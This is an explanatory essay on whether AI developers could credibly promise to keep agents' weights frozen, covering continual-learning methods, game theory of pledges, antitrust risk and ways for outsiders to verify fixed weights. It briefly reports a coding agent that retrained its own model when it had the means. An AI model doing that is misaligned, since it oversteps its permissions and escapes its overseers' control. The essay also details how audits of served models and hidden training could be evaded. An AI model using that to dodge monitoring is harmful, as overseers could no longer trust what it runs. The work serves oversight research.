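M is the memory's weights, and S is the change made to them at each step t. ℓ is the error, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which it rises fastest, so subtracting ∇ℓ makes the error smaller. The other letters are rates that the model learns to set during its original training. θ controls the size of the adjustment, η carries over part of the previous change so that a surprise also affects how the model stores what comes next, and α controls how fast old memories fade. To recall something, the model runs a query through the memory network.

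Hope applies the same idea to most of the model. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism relates the words in the context window to one another. It adapts to new text instantly but retains nothing afterwards, while the weights, which store what the model learned in training, stay fixed. Hope adds blocks of weights that change at different speeds, some after short stretches of text and others after long ones. New information enters the fast blocks first and can gradually influence the slower ones.

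In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate two little-documented languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost its ability to translate the first language once it started on the second. A version with three update speeds nearly matched the results from learning each language alone.

These results come from small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, though the researchers also fitted Hope's blocks to an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the Hope paper's lead author, also doubted Hope was enough to solve continual learning.

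Even if the designs work in large models, they will be expensive to offer to every user. A company normally saves money by running many users' requests together through one shared set of weights. If each user's weights are different, the company loses much of that saving. It also has to calculate weight changes while the model is answering and store the results.

Storage alone can make personal copies of a model expensive. The 1.7-billion-weight phone model in *Heirloom*'s example would need about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand personal copies would need 3.4 terabytes. A thousand of its 35-megabyte adapters would need only 35 gigabytes. This is one reason to expect personal learning to arrive first in adapters or small memory modules. Another is that retraining all of a model's weights is often costly and tends to damage existing abilities, according to *Continual Learning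 in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field.

Text memory also has serving costs. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out that the working memory a model needs for its context grows with the length of the text and can exceed the memory that all its weights take up. They work for Baseten, which sells services for running AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They do not favour weight updates everywhere, since they hold that continual learning costs more the more general it is.

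*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that in the first commercial uses, companies will be more likely to calculate updates separately and share them among many customers, much as Cursor does, than to give ordinary users personal weights. A company could test a shared update before releasing it, so this form of weight learning, which is the cheapest, is also the easiest to fit within a pledge that allows tested updates.

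Large business customers are the harder case. The essay describes a hypothetical market in which firms pay for models that keep training on their code, internal documents and staff messages. It compares the cost with the salary of a senior engineer, which can exceed $200,000 a year. If such a model learned a company's business faster than a good new employee, the firm might willingly pay for its own weights, and an AI company that had signed the pledge could lose the contract.

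### Whether notes can replace weight updates

HunterJay argues that most employers will never need this. After each task, an agent would write a few short notes that it always keeps in view, such as the language a client prefers, and longer documentation to look up when needed. In HunterJay's invented example, a model has a context window of one million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it completes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each one, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them.

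Notes also carry over to a new model more easily than personal weights do. A firm that had spent a year training its own version might have to repeat the work when a new model came out. One person's daily work also provides very little training data. Cursor avoids that problem by combining billions of tokens from many users, but a personal model can't. OpenClaw-RL adapted to its users within about ten sessions, which suggests that a little data may be enough to learn preferences, although those users were simulated.

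HunterJay admits that current agents are not very good at taking notes. To write a useful note, a model has to guess what a new copy of itself would not know and how that copy would interpret the note. *Continual Learning Bench* supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less from its own notes than from the full history. HunterJay proposes training models to write better notes. A model would write notes after finishing a job, new copies would attempt other jobs with those notes, and the training would reward notes that helped and penalise long ones. HunterJay has not tested this, and such training might produce dense notes that people find hard to read, which would weaken one of the main safety reasons for preferring text.

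Steven Byrnes thinks notes have a deeper limit. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a language model on data with no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then putting several textbooks on it into the model's context window. He predicts the model could not answer difficult questions that went beyond the books.

His reason is that the concepts build on one another. A reader cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding how to multiply a matrix. A language model processes its context through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, and its early layers cannot use what later layers have computed. Byrnes argues that if understanding the subject takes more steps than the model has layers, the model cannot understand the textbook. The model can write notes to itself, but it has to read them with the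 same weights, so it understands them no better than the textbook. Weeks of study would change a human student, who could then understand notes that made no sense before.

The main reply is that writing does help, because each new token can carry the result of one pass into the early layers of the next. A model might work out part of an idea, write an explanation suited to how it reads, and build on that. Training could reward it for finding such explanations. Byrnes answers that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra. Nobody has run his experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* offers only indirect evidence, since its tests do not require a model to invent a new field.

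Some researchers would combine the two approaches. *Position* (2026), a paper on modular memory, proposes that agents learn mainly through their context and stored memories, with infrequent updates to their weights. HunterJay's plan is close to this, because it relies on regular new models for gains in general intelligence and uses notes only to carry over what an agent has learned about a particular job. A pledge that permitted tested releases would allow both.

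HunterJay's argument seems stronger for ordinary office work, because most of what a new employee has to learn is information about the job. Byrnes's argument matters more for research, where companies hope agents will produce ideas nobody has written down. But one participant in the discussion replies that agents could automate AI research without inventing a subject as deep as linear algebra, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already supply most of the concepts and many easy improvements remain. If that is right, a company could keep its research agents' weights frozen for some time without falling far behind.

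## What theory says about promises between rivals

Whether companies would keep their agents' weights frozen depends on what each would gain by breaking the promise and how its rivals would respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes three situations that can look the same from outside.

In this example, two companies each choose whether to hold back learning agents or release them. The table shows one company's monthly payoff in invented units. The payoff includes profit, reputation and any harm the company itself would suffer.

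| What happens | Holding back is best anyway | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this company releases | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Only its rival releases | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both release | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If learning agents forget old skills, cost too much to run or embarrass their makers as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did, a company does better not to deploy them, whether or not its rival does. In that case, a promise to hold back would not change the company's decision.

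In an assurance game, each company prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather release the feature than be the only one without it. The outcome is stable if both hold back or if both release. To keep a promise to hold back, each company mainly needs good reason to believe that the other will keep it too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by releasing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 5 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). If the companies choose only once, both release and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by holding back. They will therefore keep a promise not to release only if breaking it carries some penalty.

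Any of the three situations could explain why leading developers don't yet seem to sell agents that retrain themselves during conversations. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a company may hold back for a while because it expects rivals to copy any release. Present restraint is therefore weak evidence of commitment. A company would give stronger evidence by refusing to sell a working learning agent to customers willing to pay for it.

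Statements by executives don't settle which game the companies are in either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These are the preferences of companies in an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, because it gains if its rivals believe it and hold back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that no company could risk slowing down alone.

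The game can also change. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about governments and superintelligence, the game rivals face depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of an uncontrolled system and uncertainty about the technology. For a promise to keep weights frozen, the winner's advantage probably matters most. It stays small if HunterJay is right that notes are enough for most jobs. But if Byrnes is right that inventing new fields takes new weights, a company that solved continual learning could suddenly find itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

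### How quickly rivals must catch a breach

Companies can keep a promise in a prisoner's dilemma if they face the same choice every month. Let T be the monthly payoff from releasing alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff when both release. Each company values next month's payoff at d times this month's, where d is between 0 and 1. Suppose rivals take k months to notice a breach, then release their own learning agents and never return to restraint.

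Keeping the promise for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it brings T for k months and P from then on, which is worth:

> [T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ] / (1 − d)

Keeping the promise is worth at least as much when R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P). Rearranged, the condition is:

> dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a company gains each month before anyone notices the breach, and the denominator is what it loses each month once rivals respond.

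With the payoffs in the table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If d is 0.9, then d⁶ is 0.53 and d⁷ is 0.48, so rivals must catch a breach within six months. They must catch it sooner if learning agents become more valuable. If T rises to 9, for example, the right-hand side is 0.75 and rivals have only two months.

The exact number of months shouldn't be taken seriously, because it depends on the choice of d. A d of 0.9 means a company values a payoff a year away at only 28 percent of the same payoff today. This is very impatient by ordinary business standards, though it may suit an industry in which nobody knows what the market will look like in a year. If d were 0.99, the two limits would be 68 and 28 months.

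In an assurance game, T is less than R, so the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds however slow detection is. But a company that doubts its rival may still release first to avoid being left behind.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a company loses its whole advantage once rivals respond. In practice, the company might keep the customers it had won and everything its agents had learned. If it went on earning 2 a month after the breach instead of 1, the limit in the first example would fall from six months to three.

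*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a lasting lead between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its technology, up to a full speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed, g. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay of L. A firm that secretly works at full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead. If g were one-half and the delay were six months, the lead would equal three months of full-speed work.

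In this model, if the risk is high enough, the firms can sustain restraint however long the delay. If the risk is moderate, they can sustain it only when the delay is short enough. If the risk is low, they cannot sustain it, because both firms earn more by racing than by holding back together.

The low-risk case matters for the pledge because the firms in the model count only their own losses. If the harm from a drifting agent falls mostly on users and third parties, the risk could be low for the companies and high for everyone else. Companies would then have no shared interest in keeping the promise, and better monitoring would not create one. Progress is also a single quantity in the model, but a frozen-weights pledge blocks only one route to it. Signatories would give up less than firms that slowed down altogether, but they might also reduce the shared danger less.

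Rivals need to know when a company is keeping its promise, as well as when it is breaking it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot restart, and whose rivals learn of the stop only later. If that delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, since a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival reacted. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm can do better by changing its own plan. Faster news can backfire at middling levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Companies could avoid that standoff by making their promises take effect on the same day.

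False alarms would also weaken the promise. Suppose that each month there were a 5 percent chance that a mistaken accusation ended restraint, whether or not anyone was cheating. This would have the same effect as multiplying d by 0.95, which cuts the limit from six months to four. Checks therefore have to be reliable as well as quick, which is difficult because neural networks are hard to inspect.

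The threat to end restraint for good may not be believable either. After a breach, both companies would earn more by renewing the promise than by punishing each other forever, and a company that expected to be forgiven would have less to fear from breaking it. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements between countries to restrain AI, suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier because each side would have more future cooperation to lose.

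### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as they mind a disaster).

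If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster is:

> 1 − μ/(en)

This applies when μ is less than en; otherwise the teams take full precautions. Adding teams increases the danger because each team becomes less likely to win. The risk from cutting corners matters to a team only if it wins, but cutting them always improves its chances of winning.

With μ and e both set at 1, the results are as follows.

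| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger instead of increasing it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

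Knowing about rivals' progress increases danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes restraint easier in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because only the second lets firms respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a single choice, so learning that a rival is close behind can only tempt a team to cut corners. When firms can respond, seeing each other's progress also discourages cheating. A useful check on the pledge would show whether a rival's weights had changed but not how well its agents performed, so that companies could react to a breach without learning how close the race was.

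### Companies that never promised

All of this assumes that the companies that matter have signed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where AI companies share safety information, would be a natural place to negotiate a pledge. But according to the law and policy site Just Security, its members don't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies.

Open-weight models make the problem harder because anyone who downloads one can set it to keep learning, and a pledge signed by the developer would not bind its users. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on December 3 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own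 index. The gap may be wider than public benchmarks indicate. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

These estimates compare general ability, not how well open-weight models would learn in use. But an outsider that starts three months behind would win customers from the signatories only if learning on the job more than made up for the gap, and the signatories could keep improving their models in the meantime. That may not happen soon for routine office work, but it might for a firm that wants an agent trained on years of its own code.

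Outsiders can weaken the promise even if no signatory cheats. By taking business from the signatories, they make the promise less valuable to keep and cheating more tempting. In the earlier example, if they took enough business to cut the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 2, and nothing else changed, the six-month limit would fall to two months. The facial recognition market has already carried on without the companies that held back.

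Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe the same problem between countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to stop but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that uses inspections and, if necessary, sanctions. A group of companies has no comparable power over outsiders, but a narrow pledge would give outsiders less chance to catch up than a complete halt would.

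In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Aether considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates. Aether thinks companies could plausibly keep such agents mostly internal, but is unsure how likely this is. The forecast is strongest if readable forms of learning prove good enough for most office jobs. Competition from outsiders is one of the things that could overturn it.

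Aether mentions that more capable open-source agents could lead companies to release their own. It also mentions pressure from regulators to avoid a large gap between what companies use internally and what they sell. This pressure could backfire, because a rule against secrecy might push companies to release agents they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Aether's forecast mostly describes companies for which holding back from public release is the best choice anyway, so it does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. Internal use would test a promise, because a company could benefit from agents that keep learning for a long time before rivals noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening that delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow a company's internal work.

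### When holding back together may be illegal

A joint promise also carries a legal risk. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat blatant cases such as price fixing as automatically illegal, as the legal publication Lawfare explains, and judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. An agreement between rival companies to withhold a feature that customers wanted would limit competition over their products, even if the motive was safety. It is uncertain how a court would treat it.

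The conditions that make a promise between rivals stable also make it look like a cartel. Economists explain price fixing in much the same way. Companies keep prices high as long as they can quickly catch anyone who undercuts them and punish the cheat by going back to competition. A pledge to keep agents' weights frozen, with shared monitoring and an agreed response to breaches, would have a similar structure.

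Even public statements can create legal risk. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In an assurance game, a company should say this to reassure its rivals. But in September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegations may fail, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements.

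AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to protect the companies' position. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, since a pledge could spare large companies from competing on a difficult new feature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether an exemption is needed, or whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. Companies can ask federal agencies for an opinion in advance, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. That would be too slow for companies deciding how to respond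 to a suspected breach.

Each company could avoid much of the legal risk by making its own promise without consulting the others, but it would then lack shared checks and an agreed response to broken promises, which matter most in a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise to test every update before release might be a better compromise. It would probably be easier to defend in court than a joint ban, because customers could still buy agents that learn and companies could still compete to improve them.

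## Whether outsiders could check that weights stay fixed

A company that promises to keep its agents' weights frozen is making three claims:

- Users get the weights that the company has declared.
- Those weights change only when the company announces a new release.
- No undeclared copy is learning anywhere else, including inside the company.

A claim that weights stay fixed is harder to check the more it covers. Anyone with an account can test the model behind a public service, at least indirectly. Showing that the model never changes between releases takes repeated tests. Showing that no copy is learning elsewhere means accounting for every chip that could run one. Seismometers can pick up a distant nuclear test, but chips give off no signal that a distant rival could detect. The checks also have to be quick, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma will keep a promise only if rivals would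 soon catch a breach.

### Comparing answers

An auditor who has a trusted copy of a model can ask the copy and the company's service the same questions. Even if the company is honest, the answers will rarely match word for word, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the auditor has to compare whole sets of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, score two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They average this score over pairs of answers from the service, pairs from the trusted copy and mixed pairs, then combine the averages:

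> D = (service with service) + (copy with copy) − 2 × (service with copy)

Suppose 50-token answers from the same source agree at 30 positions on average, but mixed pairs agree at only 26. D is then 30 + 30 − (2 × 26), or 8. If the service were running the same model as the copy, mixed pairs would also agree at about 30 positions and D would be close to zero. To check whether 8 could be luck, the auditor shuffles the two sets of answers together, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates D. If random splits almost never give a value that high, the models probably differ.

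With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for models with watermarks or compressed weights, and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor checking the pledge would therefore not need to guess what an agent had been learning.

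In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services gave answers that did not fit the weights Meta had published.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with the same method in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The test caught compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. A company might therefore pass if it gave a learning model to only a minority of its users. It might also pass if it could recognise an auditor's questions and answer them with the declared model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, and warns that a pass does not prove that a service is faithful, since the test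 covers only the answers sampled.

For most leading models, outsiders have no trusted copy of the weights to compare with. They can compare this month's service with last month's, which may reveal a change but cannot show that the company was using the declared weights to begin with.

### Watching for changes between releases

A frozen model should behave the same from one release to the next, so an auditor can learn a lot from a cheap test that runs every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao and colleagues' test would cost $146 on the same schedule.

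The cheaper test uses the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which some services return with each token of output. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these numbers. The numbers vary a little between requests, so the test compares averages and looks for shifts larger than the usual noise. On small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

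The team then watched 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services over a combined 6.9 years of observation. This suggests that a large company can keep its models stable, and that outsiders can gather evidence of that stability without the company's help.

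But only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach returned the probabilities, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that did not provide them in March 2025. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) introduce a test that needs only text. They set the service to choose its most likely token every time, then search for short prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. On these prompts the output switches between the two tokens, and even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie.

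The researchers use five such prompts with three requests each, because a single prompt would cause too many false alarms. If the tie is even and nothing has changed, three requests with the same prompt will all return the same token a quarter of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 when the change was a single training step.

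They found usable prompts for 78 percent of 131 commercial services. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days, and eight appeared to change. One of the eight was run by Together AI, whose public log confirmed that the company had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

Adapters are much harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) measured how far training moved the weights of one small model. One step of adapter training moved them about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 adapter steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. This matters because personal learning will probably arrive in adapters first. An auditor who opened a new account would have no personal adapter to test, so customers would have to run the checks on their own accounts.

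### What else changes an agent's answers

All these tests can show that a service has changed, but not that its weights have. In 2025, the chatbot Grok's behaviour on X changed three times because someone had changed its written instructions. That year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

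Hardware can also change the answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests a chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, set to choose its most likely token, gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times.

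Text memory, which the pledge allows, can also change an agent's answers from one week to the next. An auditor can rule out this cause by testing the model without its notes, tools or standing instructions, but only if the company offers that access.

Output tests are therefore better for deciding when to investigate than for proving a breach. If an hourly test showed a change in outputs, an auditor could ask the company what had caused it, and the company would then need a way to show that the weights had stayed the same.

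### Checking the weights themselves

A hash can provide part of that evidence. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. If even one weight changes, the hash will almost certainly be completely different. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so a company can publish the hash without revealing them.

A published hash proves little on its own, because the company could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Attestation connects the hash to a running machine. Secure hardware in the server measures what the machine has loaded and signs the result. Anyone can check the signature against the hardware maker's records.

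Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, uses attestation in a product for the general public. Apple keeps a public log of the software its servers may run. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's attested software is in the log, then encrypts the request so that only a server that passed this check can read it. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Apple designed this system to protect users' privacy, but an AI company could use the same design to show which weights it was serving.

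Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip to measure how much the chip's secure mode slows it down. In secure mode, the chip produced about 3 percent fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once, and about 15 percent fewer when handling one at a time. The 3 percent figure is more relevant to a busy service, though the slowdown may be different for models that run across many chips.

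The researchers consider this the most robust defence against a dishonest provider, but the provider has to agree to use it. Outsiders would also have to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider.

### A weekly audit

Suppose a company releases an agent and publishes the hash of its weights. The institute that tested the agent for dangerous abilities confirms that its copy has the same hash. Every Monday, an auditor sends a new random number to 20 of the company's servers, chosen at random. Each server returns a signed statement containing that number and the hash of the weights it has loaded. The auditor checks the signature, uses the number to confirm that the statement is new, and compares the hash with the published one.

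If all 20 hashes match, those servers had the tested weights loaded on that Monday. This is much stronger evidence than an output test gives, and the auditor never has to see the weights. But if 5 percent of the company's servers were running other weights, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them only 64 percent of the time. A company could also load different weights on Tuesday and restore the old ones by Sunday. Apple's design deals with both problems, because the phone checks the server before it sends anything.

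A bigger problem is that the hash may not cover everything that can learn. Suppose the company gives each customer a 35-megabyte adapter and retrains it every night. The hash of the base model stays the same, so the company passes every audit while its agents keep learning. The same could happen with a built-in memory module like the one in Titans, if the server calculated the hash only when it loaded the model and the module changed afterwards.

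The remedy is to hash every learned number, including those in adapters, and the software that runs the model. If that software cannot change the weights or load an unlisted adapter, a matching hash is also good evidence that nothing has changed since loading. Outsiders would have to read the software to confirm that it cannot do either, which is why Cai and colleagues say the serving software needs to be open source. Text memory could stay out of the hash, since the pledge lets it change, but the auditor would still need to confirm that the memory store held only text.

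### Recomputing old answers

Attestation shows what a server is running now. If the company keeps the right records, an auditor can also check an answer the company's model gave last month. Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, does this by recreating the random choices behind the answer.

A starting number called a seed determines all the random numbers that a model uses. For each possible next token, the system takes the model's score, ℓ, and adds a random number, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T. It then picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who has the seed and a trusted copy of the weights can repeat the calculation. If the auditor's calculation favours token a but the company's answer contains token c, the difference is:

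> gap = (ℓₐ + T·gₐ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, as they were more than 98 percent of the time in honest runs. Rounding errors usually cause small gaps, while a different model tends to cause larger or more frequent ones. The researchers averaged the gaps over many tokens and detected heavily compressed weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the company also recorded a small summary of the model's internal activity, two tokens were enough to detect heavy compression.

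The basic method adds almost nothing to the company's costs. The auditor can process a whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. But the main experiments tested compressed weights and wrong settings, not fine-tuned weights. An adapter that rarely changed the chosen token might take far more text to detect.

The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the weights, which AI companies guard closely. The auditor could work on a secure machine at the company's site. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could avoid the problem by proving that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, which is far too slow for a commercial service.

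### Telling training from ordinary use

Checks on publicly available AI services cannot find a learning agent that no customer uses. To find one, auditors would have to monitor the chips that might be running it.

Training leaves physical traces. In ordinary use, called inference, a model only runs forwards from input to output. Training adds a backward run, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward run. The system then updates the weights.

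*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector trained on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The detector identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but with only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised tasks. It also mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. At that rate, one check of 10,000 chips doing ordinary work would produce about 300 false alarms. Collecting the readings does not slow the chips, but a company that controls its own software could falsify them, so the hardware would need protection against tampering.

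An auditor could avoid relying on the company's readings by attaching a separate probe to the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200 chip running 17 models. With five seconds of data, they could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference, and their improved detector caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time.

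The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small adapter updates with ordinary inference. The detector caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time with an extra rule to check for the brief dip in power when weights update. An agent that learned from its users through an adapter might produce much the same pattern even if no one was trying to hide the learning.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's electric current while it did permitted work, then flagged any current that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, most within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, although the chip was idle for most of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

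The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and it did not include the adapter disguise that gave the other detectors trouble. An alarm also shows only that the chip is doing undeclared work, since the monitor reacted to unrelated computing and to training whose weight updates the system discarded. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

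The auditor would have to supervise the recording of permitted work, because training during the recording can leave the monitor unable to detect training. The recording would also have to cover several days. In one check, a monitor based on a recording from a single session raised false alarms on 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

Monitoring a whole data centre would take far fewer probes, but the evidence that it works is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used simulated power data for lack of real measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers another idea, recognising large training runs by the number of chips they use, but rates it as hard to do because a company could split a large job into smaller ones. Counting chips would help even less with adapters, which need little computing to train.

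The pledge does not forbid training, so an alarm in a research data centre would not be evidence of a breach, even if the detector were perfect. Detectors would be more useful if a company set aside certain chips for serving customers and promised never to train models on those chips. The company could still train on users' conversations elsewhere and bring the new weights back, but doing so would change the hash. Together, the detectors and the hash check would cover public agents fairly well.

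### Inspectors and staff

Agents that a company uses only internally are much harder to check, because outsiders cannot use a power probe to distinguish an agent that learns on the job from an ordinary training run.

An inspector with access to the company's records could check whether weights stay fixed. The inspector could ask for a list of every model that employees or other software can use, record each model's hash at the start and end of the month, and investigate any model whose hash changed without a declared release. The inspector could also check which agents have permission to start training or replace a model, since Irregular's coding agent retrained its own model when it had the means. The inspector could look for models missing from the list by comparing the company's total computing use with the jobs it had declared.

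Such an inspection would be intrusive because the same records would reveal much of the company's research. None of the detection experiments tested this kind of inspection, so its chance of finding a hidden learning agent is unknown.

Employees are another source of evidence, since the engineers who run a company's training systems would probably know if an internal agent was learning from its work. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on AI governance also titled *Position*, mention whistleblower protections as one of the existing ways to govern AI without testing models. Those protections might not cover someone who reported a breach of a voluntary promise, because the breach might not be illegal. A company could solve this by giving employees a contractual right to report suspected breaches to the auditor. A precisely worded pledge would also help, because an employee could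 report a specific change to a model's weights without arguing about what the promise was meant to cover. But outsiders couldn't rely on an employee to report a breach promptly.

### What outsiders could check now

The table below gives the most practical check for each claim. It splits the last claim between the chips that serve customers and the rest of the company. The costs for output tests are per service, and the attestation cost comes from Cai and colleagues' test on one chip.

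| Claim | Most practical check | Cost | Likely time to notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users get the declared weights | Attestation covering weights, adapters and software | About 3% of a busy chip's output | Immediate if users' devices check each server; up to a week with weekly audits |
| Weights change only at declared releases | Frequent output tests, with attestation to find the cause | $0.14 to $2.20 a year for hourly tests | About a day to several days |
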